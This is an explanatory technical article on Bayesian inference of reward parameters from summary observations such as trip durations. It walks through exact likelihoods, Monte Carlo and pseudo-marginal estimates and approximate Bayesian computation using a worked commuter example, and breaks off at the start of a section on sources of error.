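# Bayesian inference of reward parameters when the likelihood can only be simulated

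## From rewards to recorded behaviour

Reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation an agent can be in, and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses observed behaviour to infer the reward function, which represents what the agent is trying to achieve. Economists study nearly the same problem under the name dynamic discrete choice, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how the two fields independently arrived at similar mathematics. The largest published application Rawat and Rust know of is a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters, which Barnes and colleagues fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips. It captures how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery.

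That model is a single best estimate. Bayesian IRL instead produces a probability distribution over reward functions, which shows how uncertain the reward function remains after the behaviour has been observed. Computing this distribution normally requires a formula for the probability of the observed behaviour under each candidate reward function, and often nobody has a usable one. In that case, the observer has a program that can simulate the agent and a trace that the real agent left behind, such as the time a trip took.

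### Rewards, plans and a commute

The usual model of the agent's situation is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) for the next state s′ given the current state s and action a, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. An optimal policy maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards. One episode of behaviour produces a path ξ, the full sequence of states and actions.

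Reward parameters, written θ, are the unknown numbers that fix the reward function. Once θ has a definite value, a planner (any procedure that computes a policy from given rewards) can work out what the agent should do. Most planners go by way of Q-values. Q(s, a; θ) is the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally ever after, and it satisfies the Bellman equation:

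Q(s, a; θ) = R(s, a; θ) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) max_a′ Q(s′, a′; θ)

Q stands on both sides, so the planner has to solve for all the states together, usually by iterating until the numbers settle.

Kangasrääsiö and Kaski (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Summary Data*, illustrate the problem with a commuter called Alice, who can take any reasonable route to work and has preferences about the scenery. Does the length of her commute tell an observer anything about those preferences? Some numbers make the question exact. Suppose Alice has three routes:

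- The direct road takes 20 minutes and is worth −2 to her.
- The forest road takes 30 minutes and is worth −3 + F, where F is her pleasure in the forest.
- The coast road takes 30 minutes and is worth −3 + S, where S is her pleasure in the sea.

F and S are each 0 or 2 with equal probability, independently. So θ = (F, S) has four possible values, each with prior probability 1/4. Alice takes the best route, and tosses a coin if the forest and the coast tie. Traffic adds 10 minutes with probability 0.1 whichever way she goes, so it does not affect her choice. The observer records only the duration.

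| F | S | Direct | Forest | Coast | Alice takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | −3 | −3 | direct road |
| 2 | 0 | −2 | −1 | −3 | forest road |
| 0 | 2 | −2 | −3 | −1 | coast road |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | −1 | −1 | forest or coast, equally often |

The commute is a tiny MDP with one decision and three possible paths, so the planner only has to compare three numbers. We can work out the right answer on paper, which makes the commute a fair check on methods meant for problems that can't be solved by hand.

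### Inference when the whole path is on record

Bayesian inference combines a prior with a likelihood. The prior P(θ) is the observer's belief about θ before seeing any data, such as the four quarters above. The likelihood P(D | θ) is the probability of the recorded data D as a function of θ. Their product, rescaled to sum to one over θ, is the posterior P(θ | D), which is what the observer should believe about θ after seeing the data.

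Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) applied this scheme to rewards because a typical IRL problem contains too little information to determine a single answer. In their small example, an expert keeps returning to a state that leads at random to one of three others, and a high reward at any of the three would explain the behaviour.

Their data are pairs of states and actions. They assume that the expert is trying to maximise total reward, and is not, say, trying out bad actions in order to learn. They also assume that the expert's policy stays fixed over time and ignores what happened at earlier steps. Given θ, the recorded actions are then independent of each other, and the probability of each one rises with its Q-value. Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write this choice rule out as a softmax:

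π(a | s, θ) = exp(β Q(s, a; θ)) / Σ_a′ exp(β Q(s, a′; θ))

The coefficient β measures how reliably the agent picks good actions. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows its choices approach those of an optimal agent. Ramachandran and Amir write the denominator as Z and fold it into one overall constant. However, the denominator is a sum of terms that change with θ, so an exact calculation has to keep it.

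The probability of a whole path multiplies these choices with the moves of the environment:

P(ξ | θ) = P(s₀) ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ, θ) P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

This product makes the method workable. When θ concerns only rewards, the starting probability and the transition probabilities are the same for every θ. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) points out that they therefore cancel from the posterior. This leaves one softmax term for each recorded state-action pair, so an observer who has the Q-values for some θ can score a thousand steps of behaviour by evaluating a thousand of these terms.

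Suppose Alice chooses by softmax with β = 2 instead of always taking the best route, and the observer sees her turn onto the forest road. The probability of that turn is 0.87 if she likes only the forest, 0.47 if she likes both kinds of scenery, 0.11 if she likes neither and 0.02 if she likes only the sea. The four cases have equal prior probability, so dividing these numbers by their sum gives the posterior: 0.59, 0.32, 0.07 and 0.01. The observer is about 92% sure that Alice likes the forest. The chance that she likes the sea has dropped from 1/2 to about 1/3, because someone who likes both would often have gone the other way.

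Listing the cases like this is impossible with many parameters, so the usual substitute is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). At each step, the sampler proposes a new value of θ and accepts or rejects it according to the ratio of posterior densities at the new point and the old one. Over time it visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Because the sampler uses only ratios, it never has to compute the constant that rescales the posterior. It does need the Q-values, however, and in principle every proposal requires another run of the planner. PolicyWalk, Ramachandran and Amir's sampler, reduces this computation by keeping the current optimal policy and repairing it with a few planning steps whenever a proposed reward makes it suboptimal. That works in small worlds, but Chan and van der Schaar observe that training a deep Q-network, a neural network that learns Q-values,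 can take hours, and a sampler would have to repeat it thousands of times.

Current methods get round the planner by turning the calculation over. Going from rewards to Q-values means solving the Bellman equation, but going from Q-values to rewards only means rearranging it:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) max_a′ Q(s′, a′)

ValueWalk, the 2024 method of Bajgar and colleagues, proposes Q-values, computes the rewards from them, and accepts or rejects the two together. On a grid of 144 states, it took 0.77 seconds per effectively independent sample, compared with 246 seconds for PolicyWalk. Part of that gap comes from a better sampler, which follows the gradient of the posterior. When the same group used this sampler with PolicyWalk, the time fell to 18 seconds. The rest of the gap comes from proposing Q-values instead of rewards. ValueWalk is still slow on larger problems, taking 2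 to 19 hours on simulated control tasks such as balancing a pole.

Chan and van der Schaar's own method, AVRIL, took 1 to 5 minutes on those tasks. It replaces sampling with variational inference, which chooses a convenient family of distributions and searches for the member closest to the posterior. But AVRIL learns only a single estimate of the Q-values, which makes its posterior over rewards much narrower than the data justify. This August, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) introduced QVIRL in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. QVIRL fits a distribution over the Q-values themselves. They compared QVIRL, ValueWalk and AVRIL on 100 random grid worlds, checking how often an interval that should contain the true reward 90% of the time did so. The interval contained it 90% of the time for QVIRL, 89% for ValueWalk and 52% for AVRIL. QVIRL also learned to play the Atari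 games Pong and Space Invaders from raw screen images and 20 expert demonstrations, which its developers say is a first for Bayesian IRL.

With full paths, these methods have been applied to fairly large problems. But they all need the states and the actions chosen in them as input, and the observer of Alice's commute has neither.

### When only a summary survives

Kangasrääsiö and Kaski use a summary function, σ, that takes the agent's path and returns what the observer records. The function may be random, so the same path can lead to different records. The observer has a set of these summaries, the function σ, an MDP with unknown parameters θ and, optionally, a prior, and must find the posterior over θ or a point estimate. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski assume that the agent behaves optimally for the true θ, whereas Ramachandran and Amir allow for noisy choices. They also let θ contain any unknown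 parameter of the MDP, including those unrelated to reward.

For Alice, σ turns a route into a duration. Treating the traffic as part of her environment or as randomness in σ gives the same probability for each duration. If σ returns the path unchanged, the problem is ordinary IRL again. Earlier work had handled a few particular filters. In one line of research, the observer sees only the average totals of certain features along the paths; in another, the observer sees a probability distribution over the state at each moment. In slides for a 2018 talk on the paper, Kangasrääsiö and Kaski note that when some states are missing, or carry noise that is independent from step to step, one can estimate the true states and then apply standard methods. They consider this infeasible when the noise has a complicated structure or when most of the path is missing, as it is when only a duration is observed.

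Why would anyone have only summaries? Kangasrääsiö and Kaski give five reasons:

- **Occlusion.** Something blocks the view, or a sensor saturates.
- **Cost.** Logging a computer user's clicks is far easier than tracking her eyes or having her think aloud.
- **Storage.** Full paths take up space and bandwidth, so people keep the features that seemed relevant at the time.
- **Adversaries.** An opponent at poker or in the strategy game StarCraft hides what she can.
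- **Privacy.** The holder of the data releases only summaries that identify nobody.

Old datasets are another such case, because their collectors did not have IRL in mind and so had no reason to keep paths. The adversary fits the framework least well. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski assume that σ is known in advance, or can at least be estimated from a few cases where full paths are available. An opponent who decides what to conceal is also choosing σ, and her choice may depend on the goals the observer wants to infer.

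### Four obstacles between a simulator and a posterior

Without a record of the path, we have less data and cannot calculate the likelihood. The calculation can fail at several different points, which are easy to confuse, and a given problem may have any combination of these failures.

The probability of a summary is a sum over all the unseen paths that could have produced it. Alice has three such paths. An agent that can step in four directions has 4¹² sequences of twelve moves, nearly 17 million, and each further move quadruples that number. Each path still has a product of softmax terms, but the likelihood sums these products, so it no longer splits into one factor per decision.

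A traffic simulator or a physics engine can generate a next state on request, but it may offer no formula for the probability of that state. This hardly matters when the full path is observed and the Q-values are known, because the path's transition probabilities are the same under every θ and so cancel. In a sum over paths they don't cancel, because each path has its own transition probabilities and different values of θ weight the paths differently. Evaluating the sum exactly therefore requires the transition probabilities.

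Predicting what an agent with parameters θ would do requires solving that agent's decision problem, so every new θ needs its own planner run, whether the data are full paths or summaries. Rawat and Rust report that each round of policy iteration, a standard planning algorithm, takes a number of operations proportional to the cube of the number of states, unless the problem has some structure to exploit. When continuous variables are divided into steps, the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables, so six variables with ten steps each give a million states. ValueWalk's method of sampling Q-values does not carry over easily either. It relies on having as many free rewards as Q-values, so that every proposed set of Q-values corresponds to some reward function. When θ is a handful of weights, nearly all sets of Q-values correspond to no θ.

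**Summary functions that can only be simulated.** Kangasrääsiö and Kaski say they assume only that σ "can be evaluated", meaning that a program can take a path and produce a summary. This doesn't require being able to compute P(summary | path), the probability that a given path would lead to the recorded summary. In Alice's case the observer can do both, because the chance of a delay is stipulated to be 0.1. If the delays came from a detailed simulation of the city's traffic instead, the observer could still generate as many commute times as she liked for the forest road, but could not directly compute the probability of 30 minutes.

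A deterministic σ can be just as awkward. If σ returns the exact duration of a path on a continuous scale, each path has only one possible summary. A simulated path that misses the recorded time by a millisecond then gives that time zero probability, just as a path that misses by an hour does. So even though the formula for σ is known, these probabilities don't show which values of θ come close to reproducing the recorded time.

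## The exact likelihood and its Monte Carlo estimate

Suppose the observer can compute P(summary | path). She doesn't know which path the agent took, but she can consider every path in turn. For each one, she multiplies the probability that the agent took it by the probability that it would have left the record x, and then she adds up the results:

P(x | θ) = Σ_ξ P(x | ξ) P(ξ | θ)

P(ξ | θ) is the product of the probabilities of the agent's choices and the environment's transitions, just as when the whole path is on record. P(x | ξ) comes from the summary function σ and doesn't depend on θ, because the rewards affect the record only through the path. If the data are records of several episodes that are independent given θ, their likelihood is the product of these sums, one per record. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski base their exact method on this formula. They assume finitely many states and actions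 and a maximum episode length, so that the sum has finitely many terms.

### A thirty-minute commute

Alice has three possible paths, so her sum has three terms. The direct road produces a record of 30 only if there is a traffic delay, which has probability 0.1. The forest and coast roads produce a record of 30 if there is no delay, which has probability 0.9. If Alice likes both kinds of scenery, she takes each of those two roads with probability 0.5, and the sum is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.9. In the other three cases she is certain to take one road, so only one term is nonzero.

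| F | S | Alice takes | Probability of 30 minutes | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | direct road | 0.1 | 0.036 |
| 2 | 0 | forest road | 0.9 | 0.321 |
| 0 | 2 | coast road | 0.9 | 0.321 |
| 2 | 2 | forest or coast | 0.9 | 0.321 |

The four likelihoods add up to 2.8. Since the four cases have equal prior probability, dividing each likelihood by 2.8 gives the posterior.

The observer can therefore learn about Alice's scenery preferences from the length of her commute. The probability that she likes the forest has risen from 0.5 to 0.64, and so has the probability that she likes the sea. The two preferences are also no longer independent. If the observer now learned that Alice is indifferent to the sea, the probability that she likes the forest would rise to 0.9, because otherwise only a traffic delay could explain the long trip. If the observer learned instead that she likes the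 sea, that would explain the trip, and the probability that she likes the forest would fall back to 0.5.

A record of 20 minutes would have shown that Alice likes neither, since only the direct road can be that fast and she takes it only if she likes neither. A record of 40 minutes would have ruled that case out and left the other three with probability 1/3 each. A second 30-minute commute would reduce the probability that she likes neither from 0.036 to 0.004. But no number of commutes can distinguish the other three cases, because each duration has the same probability in all three.

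### The cost of listing the paths

Kangasrääsiö and Kaski tested their methods on square grids of w × w cells. The agent starts on a random cell at the edge and earns a large reward for reaching the centre. It can step in four directions, but with probability 0.05 a step fails and moves it to a random neighbouring cell. Cells may contain different kinds of terrain, and θ sets the penalty for each kind. The observer records only the starting cell and the number of steps.

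Because of the random slips, almost any route has some probability, even when the agent's policy is fixed. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski cap an episode at 10w steps. On a 9 × 9 grid that is 90 steps, each with up to four possible next cells, so there could be as many as 10⁵⁴ paths. A recorded length rules out every path of a different length, so there are far fewer paths to list for a short trip. However, typical trips get longer as the grid grows, and the number of paths grows exponentially with trip length.

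To see how long this takes in practice, Kangasrääsiö and Kaski simulated 200 records on grids of various sizes and timed the first step of each method, which finds a policy for one θ and evaluates that θ. The two approximate methods used 1,000 simulated paths. They were the Monte Carlo estimate described below and approximate Bayesian computation (ABC), which compares simulated records with the real ones. The test left out the terrain because detours would have made the paths too long for the exact method. Even so, the exact method's running time climbed steeply with grid size. The two approximate methods scaled much better and took about as long as each other. In a companion workshop paper, *Modelling Human Decision-making based on Aggregate Observation Data* (2017), they averaged a similar test over 20 runs and found the exact method infeasible on large grids.

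Adding terrain made the problem worse. When they compared the accuracy of the methods on 9 × 9 and 11 × 11 grids, they kept only trips of at most 12 steps, discarding about 3% and 7% of the records respectively. This saves time but can distort the inference, because whether a trip is short depends partly on θ. An exact analysis of the remaining records would divide each one's likelihood by the probability, given θ, that a trip takes at most 12 steps.

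### Computing the sum without a list

For a record like this one, the observer doesn't need to list the paths at all. Once the planner has produced a policy for θ, the agent's movement is a Markov chain, in which the next cell depends only on the current one. The probability of moving from cell s to cell s′ is

M(s, s′) = Σ_a π(a | s, θ) P(s′ | s, a)

Let f_t(s) be the probability that an agent now in s reaches the goal for the first time after exactly t steps. For one step, f₁(s) = M(s, goal). For longer trips, the agent has to move to some other cell and then reach the goal from there in exactly t − 1 steps:

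f_t(s) = Σ_{s′ ≠ goal} M(s, s′) f_{t−1}(s′)

These are called first-passage probabilities, and f_t at the recorded starting cell is the likelihood of a trip of t steps. They can also be computed from powers of the matrix M. If the agent stays at the goal once it arrives, the entry of Mᵗ for the starting cell and the goal is the probability of arriving within t steps. Subtracting the same entry of Mᵗ⁻¹ gives the probability of arriving at exactly step t.

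We can check this with an agent in a corridor, two cells from its goal, whose steps succeed with probability 0.95 and otherwise leave it where it is. Let fₙ be the probability that it first reaches the goal on step n. From the nearer cell, f₁ = 0.95 and f₂ = 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. From the farther cell, f₂ = 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025 and f₃ = 0.05 × 0.9025 + 0.95 × 0.0475 = 0.09025. Listing the paths gives the same f₃, because the agent can take three steps in two ways, failing on either the first or the second, and each has probability 0.045125.

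The recursion is fast because many paths share the same ending, and it computes each ending only once. A 9 × 9 grid has 80 cells besides the goal, each with at most four next cells, so ninety rounds take fewer than 29,000 multiplications. They give the probability of every length up to 90 from every starting cell. The steep climb in the run-time experiment therefore comes from enumerating the paths. The likelihood itself takes little computation on these grids, so the observer could have kept the long trips.

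The same approach works for other summaries that can be updated one step at a time. If the record is the number of forest cells the agent entered, the observer can treat each combination of a cell and a running count as one state of a larger chain. This multiplies the number of states by the number of values the count can take, so the approach becomes impractical when a summary has too many possible values. For instance, a summary that records which of the 80 cells the agent visited can take up to 2⁸⁰ values. The recursion also needs numerical values for the transition probabilities, so an observer who has only a traffic simulator can't use it directly.

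With continuous states there are infinitely many paths, and the sum becomes an integral. *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems* (Straub, Koeppl and colleagues, 2023) deals with such a case. Inverse optimal control is nearly the same problem as IRL, with costs in place of rewards. The researcher sees how a person's hand or body moves, but not the muscle commands, the noisy sensations, or the person's beliefs about where things are. Those beliefs depend on everything that happened earlier, so each new position depends on all the previous ones, and the likelihood no longer splits into simple factors.

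Straub and colleagues recover a step-by-step calculation by treating the position and the belief as one state. Given both, the past has no further influence. The researcher keeps a probability distribution over the hidden belief and updates it after each observed position. When the system is linear and all the noise is Gaussian, each update has an exact formula. For other systems, Straub and colleagues use linear approximations to the equations around a reference trajectory, which makes every distribution Gaussian. One pass through the data then gives an approximate likelihood.

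The method maximises this likelihood to obtain a point estimate, and was tested on simulated pendulum and pole-balancing tasks and on human navigation and reaching. The calculation has no simulation noise, but it has an approximation error that depends on how strongly the equations curve over the range of the noise. More computing time on the same approximation won't reduce this error. The method also requires a formula for the dynamics and a record of the positions, so it would not help an observer who knows only the duration of a trip.

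### Simulating instead of summing

The exact sum is an average of P(x | ξ) over all paths, weighted by how often the agent would take each one. The observer can therefore estimate it from a sample of paths.

In general, she could draw N paths ξ₁, …, ξ_N from any distribution q that covers all the relevant paths. Some paths will turn up more often under q than they would for the real agent, and she corrects for this by weighting each one by P(ξ | θ) / q(ξ):

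P(x | θ) ≈ (1/N) Σₙ P(x | ξₙ) P(ξₙ | θ) / q(ξₙ)

This is importance sampling. Its weights still contain the path probability, which she may not be able to compute. But if she generates the paths by running the simulator with parameters θ, then q(ξ) is P(ξ | θ). The numerator and the denominator of the weight are equal and cancel:

P(x | θ) ≈ (1/N) Σₙ P(x | ξₙ)

For each θ, the observer runs the planner, simulates N episodes, computes the probability P(x | ξ) that each simulated path ξ would have produced the actual record x, and averages these probabilities. As Kangasrääsiö and Kaski note, she no longer needs a formula for the transition probabilities, and the sets of states and actions no longer have to be finite. She still has to compute P(x | ξ) and run the planner for every θ.

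The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its expected value is exactly P(x | θ) for any N. Its noise depends on how much of the randomness the observer simulates. Suppose Alice likes neither kind of scenery, so the true likelihood of a 30-minute commute is 0.1. If the program simulates only her choice of route and the observer uses the known chance of a delay, every simulated commute scores 0.1 and the estimate is exact. If the program simulates the traffic too, each commute scores 1 when it takes 30 minutes and 0 when it doesn't. With ten simulated commutes, there is then a 35% chance that none of them match, which gives an estimate of zero. Using formulas wherever they exist and simulating only the rest therefore reduces the noise.

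### Rare records

When every simulated path scores 0 or 1, the estimate is the fraction of simulations that match the record. If the true probability is p, this fraction has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/N). Dividing by p gives the relative error, √((1 − p)/(Np)). For a record with probability 0.02 and 1,000 simulations, that is √(0.98/20), or about 22%.

A probability of 0.02 is ordinary in the grid experiment. A 9 × 9 grid has 32 edge cells, so if a trip from a particular edge cell has the recorded length with probability 0.64, the probability of that starting cell and length together is 0.64/32 = 0.02. Since θ does not affect the starting cell, the observer can start all her simulations for this record where the real agent started. This removes the noise due to the random starting cell and reduces the relative error to about 2%.

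Rarer records cause a different kind of error. A record with probability 0.0001 will have no match among 1,000 simulations about 90% of the time, so the estimate will be zero. In the remaining cases, the estimate is at least 0.001, ten times the true probability. Reducing the relative error to 10% would take about a million simulations.

A zero estimate is especially damaging when there are many records, because it makes the whole product zero however well θ explains the others. To prevent this, Kangasrääsiö and Kaski add a small constant to the estimate for each record. Their 2018 slides call it a "prior" and write it as η, and in the experiments they set it to 1/N. The table shows the results with 1,000 simulations.

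| True probability | Chance of no match | Relative error without the floor | Average estimate with the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | practically 0 | 3% | 0.501 |
| 0.02 | practically 0 | 22% | 0.021 |
| 0.001 | 37% | 100% | 0.002 |
| 0.0001 | 90% | 316% | 0.0011 |

The floor barely affects common records, but it makes rare ones look far more probable than they are, which weakens the evidence they provide. Suppose a record has probability 0.001 under one value of θ and 0.0001 under another. The likelihood ratio should be 10, but with the floor, the average estimates are 0.002 and 0.0011, a ratio of only 1.8. The floor also gives posterior probability to cases that the record rules out. A 20-minute commute proves that Alice likes neither kind of scenery, but with a floor based on ten simulations, the average likelihoods are 1.0 for that case and 0.1 for each of the other three. Together,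 the three impossible cases would get 23% of the posterior. With 1,000 simulations they would get 0.3%, since the floor shrinks as N grows.

Adding the floor η to the probability of each of K possible records has the same effect on the posterior as changing the model to assume that a fraction Kη/(1 + Kη) of the records are random errors, equally likely to be any of the K. On the 9 × 9 grid, 32 starting cells and 90 lengths make 2,880 possible records, so η = 0.001 gives a fraction of 74%. The effect is milder than this fraction suggests, because errors spread over 2,880 records add little to the probability of any one, and a trip with probability 0.02 still stands out clearly. Even so, few observers would deliberately choose a model that treats 74% of the records as errors.

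Small relative errors in the probabilities of individual records can add up to a large error in the likelihood of the whole dataset. Suppose there are 200 records, each with probability 0.02, and the observer estimates each probability from a separate set of 1,000 simulations. Each estimate has a relative standard deviation of about 0.22. The errors partly cancel, but the logarithm of the product still has a standard deviation of about 0.22 × √200, or 3.1, so the estimated likelihood is typically too high or too low by a factor of about 20. Reducing the standard deviation of the logarithm to 1 would take about 9,800 simulations for each record.

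### Continuous records

When σ returns an exact continuous quantity, running more simulations doesn't help, because a simulated value that differs even slightly from the observed one contributes zero to the estimate. Adding the floor only hides the failure, since every θ then gets the same likelihood, 1/N for each record, and the posterior is identical to the prior. Someone who saw only the posterior might conclude that the commute times contain no information about Alice's preferences.

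The observer can round the records, say to the nearest minute. The rounded data have a well-defined likelihood and simulations can match them, but rounding discards some information, and narrow intervals make matches rare again. If the record really contains measurement noise with a known distribution, it is better to include that noise in the likelihood. For example, if stopwatch error follows a known bell curve, every simulated path gets a positive score that rises as its duration approaches the recorded one. When neither option is suitable, the observer can use ABC and accept near matches.

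Kangasrääsiö and Kaski point out that full paths can cause the same problem, because the chance of simulating exactly the recorded path may be tiny. The Monte Carlo estimate may then have no matching simulations to count, even though a complete path makes the exact likelihood easy to compute by leaving only one term in the sum.

### Exact sampling with noisy likelihoods

Pseudo-marginal MCMC lets an observer sample from the exact posterior with a noisy but unbiased estimate of the likelihood. Andrieu and Roberts developed its theory in *The pseudo-marginal approach for efficient Monte Carlo computations* (2009) and credited the original algorithm to a 2003 paper by Beaumont in *Genetics*.

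If proposals in both directions are equally likely, an ordinary MCMC sampler accepts a move from θ to a proposed value θ\* with probability

min{1, P(θ\*) P(D | θ\*) / [P(θ) P(D | θ)]}

Beaumont's algorithm estimates the likelihood only for the proposal at each step and reuses the stored estimate for the current θ until the sampler accepts a move. Its samples converge to the exact posterior even when N = 1. Andrieu and Roberts show that re-estimating both likelihoods at each step generally gives the wrong distribution, although the result gets closer to the posterior as N grows.

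Alice's commute is a small example of this. Her recorded commute took 30 minutes, and the sampler starts at some θ for which one simulated commute also took 30 minutes, so the stored estimate is 1. At each step, the sampler picks one of the four values of θ at random and simulates a single commute, including traffic. If that commute takes 30 minutes, the new estimate is also 1 and the sampler moves to the new θ. Otherwise the new estimate is 0 and it stays where it is. It therefore accepts a proposed θ with probability 0.1 if that θ means Alice likes neither kind of scenery, and with probability 0.9 if it is one of the other three. Although every estimate is either 0 or 1, in the long run the sampler spends time at the four values in the ratio 0.1 : 0.9 : 0.9 : 0.9, which is the posterior in the table above.

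The general proof treats the simulator's random numbers, u, as a second unknown alongside θ. Let h(u) be the distribution from which the computer draws them, and let L̂(θ, u) be the resulting estimate of the likelihood. Consider a joint distribution over θ and u proportional to

P(θ) h(u) L̂(θ, u)

Because L̂ is unbiased, averaging it over u gives the true likelihood, P(D | θ). Multiplying this by the prior P(θ) gives the posterior up to a constant. A sampler that explores the joint distribution correctly therefore gives correct samples of θ once the observer ignores u.

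Beaumont's algorithm does explore it correctly. It proposes θ\* and draws new random numbers u\* from h. An ordinary MCMC sampler for the joint distribution would compare the joint densities at the two points and correct for the chance of proposing each set of random numbers:

[P(θ\*) h(u\*) L̂(θ\*, u\*) × h(u)] / [P(θ) h(u) L̂(θ, u) × h(u\*)]

The h terms cancel, leaving the usual acceptance ratio with estimates in place of likelihoods. The algorithm is therefore standard MCMC on a larger space, and it is exact for the same reason that any MCMC algorithm is.

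The proof also explains why the estimate must never be negative: it is used to define a probability density, which can't be negative. The sampler has to keep the old estimate because u is part of its current position, and drawing a new u without an accept-or-reject step wouldn't preserve the joint distribution. When an estimate happens to be too high, the sampler stays there for a long time, which balances the times it rejected good proposals because their estimates were too low.

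An average of probabilities is unbiased and non-negative, so the estimate for a single record qualifies. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski's estimate for a whole dataset, which they used for other purposes, does not qualify, because it uses the same simulated paths for every record and because it adds the floor.

Sharing the paths makes the errors for different records depend on each other, so the average of the product of the estimates differs from the product of their averages. Suppose Alice has two 30-minute commutes and the observer uses the same ten simulated commutes for both. If p is the true probability of 30 minutes, the estimated likelihood of the pair has an average of p² + p(1 − p)/10. This is 0.019 instead of 0.01 if Alice likes neither kind of scenery, and 0.819 instead of 0.81 in the other cases. A pseudo-marginal sampler would converge to a probability of 0.0077 that Alice likes neither,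 nearly double the true 0.0041.

The standard remedy is to simulate separately for each record, as in the estimator that *Large Sample Asymptotics of the Pseudo-Marginal Method* (2018) analyses. The estimates are then independent and their product is unbiased. However, the number of simulations per record has to grow with the number of records to keep the total noise constant. For the 200 records above, 9,800 simulations each come to nearly two million for every proposed θ. The estimator in *Unbiased approximations of products of expectations* (Lee, Tiberi and Zanella, 2017) uses most of its simulations for every record and still keeps the product unbiased. In problems of this kind, the total number of simulations it needs grows in proportion to the number of records, while the standard approach needs a total that grows with the square of that number. In two examples, one of them from ABC,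 the efficiency gain was roughly proportional to the number of records.

The floor makes each estimate too high by η on average, so the sampler no longer converges to the posterior of the original model. If each record has its own simulations, the sampler converges exactly to the posterior of the altered model, in which some records are random errors. An observer who believes her data contain such errors could choose their frequency and still have exact convergence.

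The planner can also invalidate the guarantee. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski compute policies with Q-learning, which learns from simulated experience and may not reach the optimal policy. The simulated paths then come from a slightly suboptimal agent, and simulating more paths only makes the estimate of that agent's behaviour more precise. If each estimate uses a new learning run, the sampler gives the exact posterior for an agent that learned its policy in the same way. Such an agent may or may not describe a human commuter better than an optimal one does.

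Even when all the conditions hold, the sampler may be too slow to be useful. *Pseudo-Marginal Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (2016) notes that it can mix very poorly when the estimates have a large relative variance. After one large overestimate, it may reject thousands of proposals in a row. Running more simulations per estimate reduces the problem but slows every step, so the observer has to compromise. Andrieu and Roberts mention another option, proposing new random numbers while keeping θ fixed. In reward inference, the policy for θ then stays the same, so the planner doesn't have to run again.

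However, every proposed change to θ requires a planner run. On a 9 × 9 grid, Kangasrääsiö and Kaski's Q-learning takes 18,000 training episodes to find one policy. A sampler that tried 10,000 values of θ would need 180 million episodes, before simulating any of the paths it uses to estimate the likelihood.

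## Approximate Bayesian computation

Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) needs only a program that turns simulated paths into simulated records, whereas the Monte Carlo estimate needs a formula for P(x | ξ). The observer simulates a whole dataset for some θ and checks whether it agrees with the real one.

Let δ be a discrepancy, a function that takes two datasets and returns zero if they are identical and a positive number otherwise. If D is the real dataset and D_sim is a dataset simulated with parameters θ, then

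P(D | θ) = P(D_sim = D | θ) = P(δ(D_sim, D) = 0 | θ)

This is exact because the likelihood of D is, by definition, the probability that the simulator produces D. But exact matches are rare or, with continuous records, impossible. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski therefore replace the likelihood with P(δ ≤ ε | θ), where the tolerance ε is the largest discrepancy that still counts as a match.

### The rejection algorithm

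The simplest form of ABC never computes this probability. It repeats five steps until it has kept enough values of θ:

1. Draw θ from the prior.
2. Run the planner to find the policy for θ.
3. Simulate as many episodes as the real dataset contains, and pass each path through σ.
4. Compute the discrepancy δ between the simulated records and the real ones.
5. Keep θ if δ ≤ ε, and discard it otherwise.

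Each value of θ turns up as often as the prior dictates and survives with probability P(δ ≤ ε | θ). The surviving values are therefore samples from

P_ε(θ | D) = P(θ) P(δ ≤ ε | θ) / Σ_θ′ P(θ′) P(δ ≤ ε | θ′)

When the tolerance ε is 0, the approximate posterior is the true posterior. As ε grows, every simulation eventually counts as a match and the approximate posterior becomes the prior.

Suppose Alice's commute took 30 minutes, and the observer makes 4,000 draws from the prior, about 1,000 for each of the four values of θ. The discrepancy is the difference in minutes. With zero tolerance, the algorithm keeps about 100 draws for the case where Alice likes neither kind of scenery, and about 900 for each of the other three. These 2,800 draws are in the ratio 1 : 9 : 9 : 9, which is the correct posterior. With a tolerance of 10 minutes, simulated commutes of 20, 30 and 40 minutes all match,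 so the algorithm keeps all 4,000 draws and returns the prior.

A 20-minute commute loses even more information. It is possible only if Alice likes neither kind of scenery, but with a 10-minute tolerance, the algorithm also keeps the 30-minute draws, which make up 90% of the draws in the other three cases. It therefore estimates the probability that she likes neither as 0.27 instead of 1.

Sisson, Fan and Beaumont (2018) explain in *Overview of Approximate Bayesian Computation* that the ABC posterior is an average of the exact posteriors for all the datasets within the tolerance, with each dataset weighted by its probability when θ is drawn from the prior. For Alice, records of 20, 30 and 40 minutes have probabilities 0.225, 0.7 and 0.075, and the exact posterior probabilities that she likes neither kind of scenery are 1, 0.036 and 0. The weighted average is 0.25, which is the prior probability.

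In a larger example, Sisson and colleagues infer how densely microscopic particles occur in a block of steel from the 112 particles visible in one slice. About 25,000 of 5 million draws from the prior reproduced the count exactly, an acceptance rate of 0.5%. Tolerances of 10 and 20 particles raised the rate to 10.5% and 20.5%. The resulting posteriors were centred in roughly the right place but too wide, because they also included values of θ that fit 102 or 132 particles better than 112.

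### Three sources of error

Li and Fearnhead (2015), in *On the Asymptotic Efficiency of Approximate Bayesian Computation Estimators*, separate the errors caused by data compression, the tolerance, and the finite number of simulations.

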